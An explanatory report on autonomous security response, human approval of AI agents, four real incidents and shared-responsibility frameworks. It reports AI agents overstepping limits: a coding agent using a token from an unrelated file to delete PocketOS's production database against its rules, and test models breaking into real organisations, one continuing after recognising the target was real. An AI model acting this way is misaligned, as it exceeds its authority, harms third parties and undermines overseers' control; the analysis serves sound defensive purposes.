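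Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate is some evidence that experienced users are still paying attention. But it doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and part of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

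The lesson applies only partly to autonomous response. A programmer can watch an agent write code for several minutes and stop it halfway. Isolating a laptop takes about a second, which is too fast for a person to interrupt, and at night there may be nobody watching. The nearest equivalent is to release the laptop quickly afterwards, or to stop the system after its second isolation instead of its twentieth. Monitoring can replace approval only if a person can respond faster than the harm builds up.

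The agent can also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. When the evidence is mixed, a security agent might ask, for example, whether the IT department is rolling out a password manager. Anthropic warns that its model may not ask at the right moments, so a company shouldn't rely on this instead of fixed limits.

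In the API data, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are a poor guide to security products. Still, if the same rate held and a company required approval only for irreversible actions, the approver with 240 requests a day would see about two. That would clear the queue, but the approver would no longer see most requests to isolate the billing server, because the system can technically reconnect it.

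### Confidence, reversibility and blast radius

A company that can't have people approve every action needs a rule for which ones to send them. It could let the system act alone when the system has high confidence that an attack is real, when someone can undo the action, or when the action would affect few systems or people. The table applies simple versions of these rules to four invented requests.

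| Requested action and confidence in the alert | Act alone above 90% confidence | Act alone if reversible | Act alone if at most five staff lose access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate one laptop, 60% | Ask | Act | Act |
| Isolate the billing server, 50% | Ask | Act | Ask |
| Permanently delete a phishing email from one inbox, 99% | Act | Ask | Act |
| Isolate the only medication terminal on a hospital ward, 95% | Act | Act | Act |

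The confidence rule requires a person to approve action on the laptop, even though a mistake would cost $200. It lets the system isolate the hospital terminal because the alert is probably right, but the effect on patients doesn't depend on whether the alert is right. Raising the threshold to 99% would require approval for more laptops and still let the system, at 99.5% confidence, isolate a machine that nurses can't do without. The confidence figure may also be wrong, as it can be during a migration.

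Reversibility is a better test of what a mistake can do, but it is easy to apply too narrowly, by checking only whether the system can be restored. Suppose staff reconnect the medication terminal after ten minutes with every record intact. The rollback has worked, but in the meantime a nurse who couldn't look up a patient's allergies gave a dose from memory, which can't be undone.

In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security vendor Forescout warns that in medical, public-sector and industrial systems, the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. A company should therefore ask how much lasting harm would build up before someone noticed the mistake and undid it. Ten minutes offline is harmless for a meeting-room computer but could be fatal on a hospital ward. Even a server that takes one second to reconnect can be offline all night if nobody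 notices until 8 a.m.

Some irreversible actions do little harm. A needless message asking an accountant whether she installed a new program wastes only a minute of her time. Permanently deleting an obvious phishing email from one inbox also does little harm, unless an investigator needs the email later.

Blast radius is the best of the three for the billing server because it counts the people who depend on the server. It fails on the ward because the rule in the table counts the three nurses who use the terminal but not their thirty patients. It also requires an accurate dependency map. If the map omits forty automated jobs that sign in with one person's account, disabling that account appears to affect only that person.

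These rules are rough substitutes for parts of the same calculation. Confidence is an estimate of *p*, while blast radius and reversibility help to estimate *C*. None of them covers *D*, the harm from waiting, so a company that uses all three could still send an urgent request to someone who won't see it until morning.

The NCSC has proposed a broader framework for judging how risky a defensive action is. In Global Security Mag, Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape lists its factors as potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. Scoring criticality separately from recoverability is an improvement, since shutting down an important system then can't be rated low-risk merely because someone can switch it back on.

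The scores still need evidence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon wants more research into proving that "low risk" actions really are low-risk. One of his examples is using AI to analyse traffic logs and prove that an organisation knows every route clients use to connect. The organisation could then block an unexpected route without first asking someone whether a customer uses it.

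When a requested action is both urgent and disruptive, the system may be able to take a smaller step while it waits for approval. It could block only the suspicious connection to the billing server and ask the on-call lead whether to isolate the whole machine. This lowers *D* with less disruption than isolating the machine. The block should last until the lead answers.

### When the attacker wants the system to act

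Many companies lock an account after several wrong passwords. The rule stops people from guessing passwords, but it also lets anyone who knows an employee's username lock that employee out. An autonomous response system creates the same problem with every action it can take. An attacker who can't shut down the billing server directly might make it look infected so that the company's security product disconnects it.

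The confidence rule fails here because the attacker is real, so the alert isn't a false positive and *p* may be close to 100%. But if the attacker wanted only the outage, isolating the server prevents no loss and completes the attack. The system would also have to identify the attacker's purpose, which is much harder to infer from telemetry than the attacker's presence.

A cap limits this damage, to $4,000 a day for the invented company's laptops. But the attacker can use up the cap by triggering alarms on unimportant machines. The NCSC advises defenders to use a similar tactic against attacking agents, by planting decoys that waste their time and limited attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A defender can set separate caps for different departments, so that alarms in the sales office don't use up finance's allowance.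 When the system reaches a cap, it should call a person and keep taking narrower actions, such as blocking single connections.

An attacker can flood a human approver too, so requiring approval for everything wouldn't solve the problem. After dozens of trivial requests, a tired approver may accept an action that takes down the billing server or miss one that would have stopped the attack. A sudden surge in requests should therefore bring in a second approver instead of adding to the first one's queue. Anthropic uses a similar trigger in Claude Code to switch from automated back to manual approval. The switch happens if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress.

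For the most disruptive actions, the company can also require evidence from two separate sources, such as the server's endpoint software and the company's sign-in records, so that an attacker has to manipulate both. This will delay some correct isolations, so it makes sense for the billing server but not for a laptop. The system should have no access to the tank alarm, since shutting it down could be what an attacker wants.

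It is hard to tell how often attackers do this, because a provoked outage can look like an ordinary false positive in the records. A company that sees several wrongful isolations of the same valuable machine should consider whether an attacker provoked them before it blames the detector.

### Can human approval keep pace?

Critics of human approval start with the volume of requests. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, contrasts a reviewer who can read ten outputs a day closely with one who faces 100,000 and approves whatever arrives. Ferguson argues that security operations running at human speed will struggle against attacks running at machine speed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) makes the related commercial argument that checking every command becomes a bottleneck once agents run for hours or in parallel. All three sources sell technology or services,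 but the 240-request calculation doesn't depend on their interests.

Supporters of human approval mostly want it for only some actions. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs recommends approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with tested rollback, and having a person decide on changes whose impact is broad or uncertain. According to Information Security Buzz, the NCSC tells organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

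Hardly anyone wants a person to approve every laptop isolation or wants an unsupervised agent to control a hospital. The two sides disagree about actions that are both urgent and costly, such as isolating the billing server while ransomware spreads at three in the morning. Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that the obstacles here are more organisational than technical. A defender has to keep the business running, so it can't let an agent break things the way an attacker can. Lohn likewise lists the defender's need for reliability among the attacker's advantages. Krell replies that attackers have constraints too, because an agent that hits the wrong target can expose its operator to arrest.

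The studies of approvers don't settle what to do about the billing server, because none of them tested an incident lead who receives two well-documented requests a month. Such a lead may do far better than the people in those studies, or may be so out of practice that the first real request takes half an hour to understand. A company can find out by running a few unannounced drills, including at night, and recording the lead's response times and mistakes.

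## What went wrong in incidents where one part was missing?

The billing server in the earlier examples is invented, so nobody has ever had to explain to its customers why it went down. In four real incidents, software with power over other people's systems did harm, and the companies involved gave public explanations:

- In April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software quarantined a Windows system file on its customers' computers.
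- In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows machines.
- In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company.
- Between April and July 2026, Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during security tests.

Only the McAfee incident involved an autonomous response, and it is a borderline case. CrowdStrike's product crashed but took no containment action, PocketOS's agent was writing software, and Anthropic's models were acting as the attacker. The incidents are still comparable because in each one, one party supplied a powerful product, another party's systems were at risk, and the harm depended on capability, context, mandate, authority or access.

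### McAfee's antivirus update, April 2010

Antivirus software in 2010 relied heavily on signatures, descriptions of known malware that vendors updated frequently. On 21 April, McAfee released a set numbered 5958. According to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, the new signatures identified the valid file svchost.exe as malicious on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Problems began when McAfee's software tried to clean the file.

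Windows uses svchost.exe to run many of its background services. Microsoft (2010) warned that a computer would restart repeatedly once the antivirus software had quarantined the file. Other computers kept running but lost their network connection. Malware often injects itself into the svchost.exe process, as Krebs on Security (2010) pointed out the same day, so a detection involving the file was plausible, but the signature also matched the healthy file.

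The software took a defensive action that nobody approved, so this was an autonomous response. It was a borderline case because the software followed a fixed rule, as a playbook does.

Customers had given a mandate of sorts by installing a product meant to remove infected files. The product also had the access it needed, because antivirus software must be able to change system files to clean infected ones. The weak part was McAfee's capability to tell a virus from a Windows file. Unlike with the payroll schedule, McAfee needed no context from the customer, because the file is a standard part of Windows. McAfee could have checked every new signature against a clean copy of the operating system.

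McAfee tested its signatures, but not on the right system. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports that the company blamed a change in its quality assurance environment. According to 404TechSupport, which drew on remarks by McAfee's chief executive and a visiting engineer, an engineer with about 15 years at the company had altered the test environment to match that of a government defence customer. Nobody restored it, so the tests no longer revealed the problem on XP with Service Pack 3. If this second-hand account is right, McAfee had adapted its tests to one customer and stopped checking a system that many others used.

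Customers could have limited the damage. The signatures reached machines that updated automatically, according to the blogger vasudevg (2010), in *[FIX]*. A company that tried each release on ten spare computers first would have lost only those ten. The drawback is that all the other computers go without the newest signatures for a few hours with each release.

A cap like the one in the invented company's ransomware row would also have helped. If the antivirus software had counted quarantines across the company and stopped at five, 1,995 of the 2,000 laptops would have kept working. But each copy of the software acted alone, and on each computer the fault looked like one infected file, which was no reason to stop.

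The repair shows why the Security Autonomy Matrix classes quarantining a file as a delete. According to ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, McAfee's repair tool suppressed the false detection, then looked for a good copy of svchost.exe in two Windows folders and finally in quarantine. The computer then had to restart. The procedure is simple, but a computer with no network connection can't download the tool, so someone has to bring it. At 15 minutes each, repairing 2,000 laptops would take 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of work for one technician. The quarantine had disabled the network connection through which the rollback would normally arrive, a danger worth checking for in any containment product.

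McAfee quickly issued corrected signatures, and US-CERT told users to install them before running another scan. McAfee's chief executive apologised, and the company offered to pay customers' reasonable repair expenses.

### CrowdStrike's content update, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on each computer. CrowdStrike updates it by releasing new versions and, more often, by sending small content files that give the existing sensor new patterns to look for. On 19 July 2024 it released one of these files "as part of regular operations", according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

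The file was part of a new kind of detection for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The Hacker News (2024) describes several shortcomings, most prominently a mismatch in the number of inputs. The detection had 21 inputs, but the part of the sensor that read the content received only 20. This did no harm until a content file needed the missing input. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and because it runs deep inside Windows, its failure crashed the whole computer.

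Microsoft estimated that the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes disrupted services at hospitals, airlines and other organisations, so the number of devices affected is a poor measure of how far the disruption spread.

More than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The 99% figure is close to normal, because the number varies by about 1% from week to week. The 97% figure overstates the recovery of the crashed machines, because it also counts sensors that never crashed. If a fifth of all sensors had crashed, a figure invented for illustration, 97% online would mean that 15% of the crashed machines were still down after five days.

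A company could have switched off every automatic response and still lost its computers that morning, because the failure didn't come from a decision to contain a threat. The sensor hadn't misclassified a legitimate program as an attack. Even an excellent error rate for isolations would not have warned customers of the failure, and an approver would have had no request to refuse.

Customers had no authority over when they received content updates. They could run an older version of the sensor, as many companies do to let others discover the faults in a new one, but that setting didn't cover content files. A cautious customer therefore received the faulty file as soon as everyone else. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, so any company that could have delayed content by two hours would have avoided it completely. The update process also had no way to use what customers knew about their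 own operations, such as when an airline's planes are boarding or when a hospital's wards change shifts.

CrowdStrike controlled nearly everything else, including the code, the tests and the release process. It could have compared the number of inputs the file expected with the number the sensor supplied, made the sensor reject a file that needed a missing value, or sent the file to a small share of computers first. Customers could only prepare for recovery, for example by keeping a few machines without the CrowdStrike product for essential work.

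To address faults in the product, CrowdStrike added the missing check to the sensor on 25 July and planned to make it generally available on 9 August, with a hotfix for older versions from 7.11 onwards. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) adds that the company hired two independent security firms to review the sensor's code and quality control. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike also promised to release content in stages and let customers choose when and where it arrives, which limits the damage from faults that nobody has found yet.

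That choice gives customers some of the responsibility. A hospital could install new content on office computers at once and on ward terminals a few hours later, using the office computers as a test. During those hours, the terminals would miss any attack that only the new content can detect. A hospital that leaves every machine on immediate delivery has also made a decision, perhaps without noticing. Delta Air Lines went to court over the separate question of who should pay for an outage like this one.

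### PocketOS's deleted database, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It hosted its database with Railway, a cloud provider. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers use them.

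The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required an API token, a string of characters that proves to Railway's systems that a request has permission. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

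The backups seemed to be gone too, and the most recent one PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

This is the clearest published example of access exceeding authority. It wasn't an autonomous response, because the agent was writing software rather than defending a system. PocketOS had given the agent a task in staging, and the agent's rules prohibited destructive commands the user hadn't requested, but the token allowed far more. The agent also lacked context, since it apparently treated deleting the volume as a change to staging only.

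The company, the infrastructure provider and the agent's vendor place the fault differently. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When Tom's Hardware reported the data's return in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Cursor sets out its general position in its documentation, *Agent Security*.

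| Question | PocketOS | Railway | Cursor's documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why could the token delete the database? | Every token had full power, and Railway gave no warning | Narrower tokens existed, but the way to create them didn't make the choice obvious | Outside its scope |
| What should have stopped the deletion? | A confirmation by Railway that an agent can't complete, and Cursor's advertised guardrails | A 48-hour delay, which the dashboard had and the API lacked | A person's approval of the command, required by default |
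| What happened to the backups? | They were in the same volume and went with it | They only looked unavailable, and copies for disasters existed elsewhere | Advises version control for files the agent edits |

Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token had more access than the work required and that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. They disagree about whether Crane could have avoided this. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes him as saying he had "no idea" that it could do anything else. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token could cover just one environment.

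A token restricted to staging would have saved the database. But managing a live service's domains presumably requires access to production, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention a project token that can change domains but not delete volumes. If there was none, Railway could still blame PocketOS for choosing the broadest token, but even the narrowest one suitable for Crane's purpose might have been able to destroy the database.

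Railway had an earlier case to learn from. On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's loss, another customer tried to fix a failing database by removing one of two storage volumes and chose the wrong one. The customer had used the same API request, and asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the API's documentation warned, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. The post describes a person's mistake and mentions no AI agent, so the missing delay endangered anyone who used the API. Agents increased the danger by acting faster and on weaker grounds.

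Cursor's part is the hardest to judge. The agent deleted the volume with a terminal command, and by default Cursor requires a person to approve such commands. Cursor says its sandbox also blocks network access by default, although commands that a customer has listed as trusted run outside the sandbox. So either someone approved the command, someone had relaxed the defaults, or Cursor's controls failed. Crane doesn't say which in his post, but he cites a bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, in which an agent kept running commands after a user had told it to stop, so a failure is plausible. If PocketOS had turned on automatic approval, much of the responsibility moves back to PocketOS, because Cursor tells customers in its documentation to do that only if they accept the risk.

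Cursor's documentation also describes weaker protection than its marketing does. Crane quotes Cursor's claim that its "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that would destroy production environments. By September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* described its settings for running commands without a prompt as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". A customer who has read only the marketing might store a powerful token where the agent can find it. As of August 2026, Cursor's *Run Modes* says that by default the agent can read files outside its workspace without asking.

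Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of why it acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such systems generate text from patterns and the current conversation, and may try to please the user. An agent asked an angry question is likely to apologise, whether or not the apology describes what happened. The record of the agent's commands, together with the file where it found the token, is better evidence.

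Several safeguards could have prevented the loss or reduced it, and they differ in how much they depend on people:

- Railway could have applied its 48-hour delay to the API. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so he would have had plenty of time to undo the deletion.
- PocketOS could have kept the token out of files that the agent could read. This works only if everyone on the team remembers to do it with every token.
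- PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another provider. The live service would still have stopped, but the rental firms would have lost hours of bookings instead of months.
- A person could have refused the command. Given how rarely the testers in Anthropic's experiment did so, this is the least dependable of the four.

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion through the API or deleting the backups. It also recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April. Abdelwahab has promised to review how customers create tokens but gave no date. Crane had asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation by text message or email that no agent could complete. That would also stop the scheduled scripts that legitimately delete old volumes at night, whereas a delay lets them run and still leaves time to notice a mistake. However, a customer who urgently needs to erase leaked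 data now has to wait.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose the projects an agent may reach. Both features are improvements, but his claim that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the customer has given it access to that project.

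In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one customer wrote that there was no problem as long as you didn't leave a production key in a random file. That is good advice, but relying on it alone means that protection depends on one party never making a mistake. Another person in the thread had added a second backup.

### Anthropic's security tests, April to July 2026

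Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models, supplied the environment. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, and in three incidents a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. In the most serious incident, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

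In these incidents, Anthropic supplied the model and Irregular supplied the environment, and the limit on what the model could reach depended on both. The models were attacking rather than carrying out autonomous response, but a security vendor and its customer are in the same position when an agent runs with the vendor's model and the customer's credentials.

Setting a boundary takes at least three jobs: defining which systems the model may attack, making the others unreachable, and watching for a breach. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which set no limits on where the model could search for the hidden text. The internet connection stayed open in Irregular's environment. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it until July. Both could have read the test records or network logs more thoroughly, and checking every route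 to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem.

The capability was present, and the mandate was clear enough because Anthropic wanted to know what its models could do. The context was false because the prompt described an environment that didn't exist. Neither company had authority over the three organisations' systems or could have granted it. Limits on access should have made these other gaps harmless, because a model with no route to the internet can't reach a real company's systems, however wrong its context is.

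The tests also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released models, a deliberate choice made to measure the model itself. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Without them, the boundary was the only dependable barrier, and nobody had confirmed that it was there.

The last barrier was the model's own judgement, which varied. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered this possibility early on but then went back to concluding that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but only after it had broken in. Newer models may behave better, but Anthropic warns against reading too much into three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

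The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic found all three by the next day. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a hundred random records every week for three months would have had roughly a 5% chance of seeing one of them. An automatic alarm for any outgoing connection would have been much more useful, because there should have been none.

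Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour fits what their makers intend). The false prompt and the open connection support this view. The four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on are evidence against it, and Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in blaming their surroundings. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to get problems fixed on both sides, but it doesn't establish who left the connection open. Irregular is conducting its own investigation, and Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

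Checking the connection would not have been enough in OpenAI's case. Anthropic points out that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, while Anthropic's own models used a path that was already open. A company that relies on isolation therefore has to both confirm that the barrier exists and assume that a capable model might get through it.

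Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the review began. It plans to monitor test records continuously and examine its suppliers' environments more rigorously. It has also urged other AI companies to run similar reviews. The incidents also led to organisational changes and a temporary halt in AI training, according to an automatically generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

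### The missing part in each case

| Incident | Autonomous response? | What was missing | Who could have prevented the harm | Main change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McAfee, 2010 | Borderline, because a fixed rule triggered the quarantine | Capability to tell a Windows file from a virus | McAfee; customers could have limited it by trying updates on a few machines | Corrected signatures and a repair tool |
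| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No, a faulty update | Customers' authority over the timing, and a sensor that could survive a bad file | CrowdStrike | An added check in the sensor, staged releases and customer control over content |
| PocketOS, 2026 | No, a coding agent | A limit on access to match the agent's authority | PocketOS and Railway, and possibly Cursor | A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API |
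| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | No, simulated attacks that reached real systems | An enforced boundary, and a true description of the environment | Anthropic and Irregular | More monitoring and stricter checks of suppliers |

Vendors and suppliers appear often in the fourth column, but this may reflect which failures become public. A fault at McAfee or CrowdStrike reaches many customers on the same day, and the vendor has to explain it. If a security product isolates a company's billing server for a night, the company has little reason to tell anyone. None of the four incidents resulted mainly from a customer's failure to record which systems its business depended on. Such failures may be rare, or companies may just keep them private.

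Failures to act are even harder to find. If ransomware spread through a company while an approval request sat unread, newspapers would report the attack, but few readers would learn about the request. The public record may therefore overstate the danger of acting without approval relative to the danger of waiting.

Most of the explanations also come from companies with something to lose. McAfee, CrowdStrike and Anthropic each described their own mistakes, and Crane had contacted lawyers before he heard that Railway could recover the data. Hindsight makes the missing safeguard look obvious in every case. CrowdStrike's sensor presumably read many content files without trouble before July 2024, and nobody published an analysis of those.

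None of the four cases involved a security product that chose its own actions, which is where evidence would be most useful. McAfee's and CrowdStrike's products followed fixed instructions, and the agents at PocketOS and in Anthropic's tests weren't defending anything. An AI agent that investigates alerts and chooses which servers to isolate could stop a business by isolating the wrong one, and it could fail in ways that none of these incidents reveals.

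## How do published frameworks divide responsibility?

PocketOS and Railway argued about who should have prevented the deletion only after the database had gone. Several suppliers and industry groups have published guidance that tries to settle such arguments before an agent starts work:

- Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* extends the cloud model to AI.
- AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has guidance for customers who build agents with its AgentCore service.
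- Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the parts of an agent and how each can go wrong.
- CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, divides an AI system into five layers.
- The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) gives every agent an owner who answers for it.

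The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reports that a comparison of all five found no agreement on who is accountable for an agent's behaviour, and only two sets of guidance that assign ownership of an agent's identity. The documents support the first finding well, but the second is less clear.

### What the suppliers ask of customers

Microsoft divides AI into platform, application and usage layers. The provider typically secures the infrastructure and the environment that hosts the model, and supplies platform-level controls such as content filters. The usage layer covers what people enter into the system and the rules and oversight the organisation puts in place.

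The division depends on what the customer buys. In an e-book on AI security, Microsoft explains that a company building its own model on rented computers secures the model, the data and the applications. A company that buys a finished product such as Copilot does much less, but it still secures the data and manages how people use the service, which includes user training, identity and access, and data governance.

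Most companies would buy autonomous response as a finished product, so they would mainly be responsible for usage. However, it is hard to say who is "using" a security agent that isolates a server when no staff are on duty. According to TecnoAndroid, Microsoft's matrix leaves the customer responsible for actions whichever kind of service it buys.

SoftwareOne's *Building a Shared Responsibility Model for Agentic AI* describes a similar division for Agent 365, Microsoft's system for governing agents. Microsoft provides the monitoring, policy enforcement and audit tools, while the customer configures them and is responsible for the outcomes of actions that agents take under human authority. It is debatable whether an isolation that nobody approved falls under human authority. It arguably does if an executive's mandate covers it, but not if it results from a default setting that no executive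 discussed.

Anthropic divides the agent itself into four components. For the agent that investigated the accountant's laptop, they would be:

- the model, which judges whether the program is malicious
- the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model, such as the limit of five isolations
- the tools, such as the endpoint product's isolation command
- the environment, meaning where the agent runs and which systems it can reach

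A well-trained model can still do harm if any of the other three is badly set up. Anthropic therefore asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent, and says security depends on every party's choices.

The post doesn't say who owns each component. Anthropic drew no line between its responsibilities and its customers' like the one cloud providers drew, although Backslash Security claims that it "has drawn the same line" for agents. Responsibility for the harness would be hard to divide, since the vendor may write most of the instructions, the customer may add the limit of five, and a third company may supply the software that runs them.

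CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had no published shared responsibility model for AI. According to TecnoAndroid's description of AWS's AgentCore guidance, whoever assembles the system has final responsibility for the agent's behaviour and permissions, and should put controls in the infrastructure outside the agent. One such control would be a small program that holds back the sixth isolation.

This rule is clear for a company that builds its own agent but less clear for one that buys it, because the vendor assembled the agent but the customer connected it to the endpoint software and gave it credentials.

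### CoSAI's five layers

CoSAI says that after an incident, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model. To address this, it divides the system into components, grouped into five layers, and makes exactly one party accountable for each component.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable parties | Examples of evidence |
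| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Business and Usage | Rules, compliance and the decision to use AI | The organisation | AI policy, risk register, training records |
| AI Information | Data, and what information agents can reach | The organisation and the model provider | Data protection assessments, records of where data came from |
| AI Application | The product built on the model | The application developer and the agentic provider | Safety tests, override tests, records of the agent's actions |
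| AI Platform | The service that hosts and runs the model | The platform provider and the model provider | Independent audit reports, guardrail settings |
| AI Model Provider | Training the model and securing its supply chain | The model provider | Documentation of the model's limits, reports of simulated attacks |

The agentic provider supplies the software that lets a model plan and use tools. A security vendor is normally the application developer and may also be the agentic provider.

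Three of the layers have two accountable parties. This is consistent with the rule because a layer contains several components, and each can have its own accountable party. For instance, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for a model's built-in safety systems, and the cloud or platform provider accountable for the computers the model runs on.

CoSAI also separates the accountable party from the responsible one, much as SiliconANGLE does. For identity and access management, the platform provider is responsible for operating the controls, and the organisation is accountable for the result. But for an application's safety systems, the developer is accountable, and the organisation is responsible for work such as configuration.

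The summary matrix in the same document is harder to follow. For a company that runs its own AI on rented computers, it marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". According to the legend, "customer-owned" means the customer has full accountability, while "provider-managed" means the provider owns and operates the layer. The tables for individual components are a better place to start.

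### When the agent acts alone

CoSAI assigns more accountability to vendors as an agent becomes more independent. It uses six levels of autonomy, which don't match the five in the Security Autonomy Matrix.

| CoSAI level | What the person does | What the agent does | Who mainly answers for the agent's behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, no automation | Carries out everything | Supplies information | The user or organisation |
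| L1, human-initiated | Starts each action | Carries out single steps | The user or organisation |
| L2, human-approved | Approves the plan | Acts after approval | The application developer |
| L3, human-supervised | Watches the agent work | Acts within guardrails | The application developer |
| L4, human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Acts alone within one domain | The application developer and the agentic provider |
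| L5, full autonomy | Reviews afterwards | Decides across domains | The application developer and the agentic provider |

In the invented company's ransomware row, the system may isolate laptops at L3 on the Security Autonomy Matrix, and the on-call lead handles exceptions. The same arrangement is L4 on CoSAI's scale, so an engineer who copied "L3" from one document to the other would record the wrong accountable parties and collect too little evidence.

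At CoSAI's L0 and L1, ordinary logs and a list of permitted tools are enough. L2 and L3 also require evidence that the approval step or guardrails work, and a test every three months to confirm that people can override the agent. L4 and L5 require a kill switch test every month or after each deployment, full records of the agent's actions, regular reviews of its permissions, and tests of every escalation procedure. An organisation with an L5 agent should also monitor it continuously and stage attacks against it at least every three months.

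Most of this evidence shows that controls exist, not that the agent isolates the right machines. CoSAI's minimum list for an agentic provider includes a description of the agent's behaviour, documentation of the override and an independent audit report, but not the share of isolations that were wrong. CoSAI publishes more detailed requirements in a companion workbook, but a customer should ask for that figure regardless.

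Some of CoSAI's sample response times are also too short for a person to meet. For a safety violation, the example is a halt within about ten seconds, on the authority of an incident commander. Nobody can wake up, read a message and make that decision so quickly. In practice, software would have to stop the agent, and the commander would decide when to restart it.

### Does shared accountability break the rule?

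For agents at L4 and L5, CoSAI gives the agentic provider "shared accountability with the application developer" for the agent's behaviour. The organisation remains accountable for the boundaries of autonomous operation, the escalation policy and the means of intervening. If the agent wrongly isolates a server, the provider, the developer and the organisation all seem to be accountable, although the framework requires a single accountable party.

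Splitting the work into components resolves the organisation's part of the conflict, because setting a boundary and staying within it are separate jobs. The organisation is responsible for its choice if it permitted the agent to isolate servers, but the vendor's side is responsible if the organisation excluded servers and the agent isolated one anyway.

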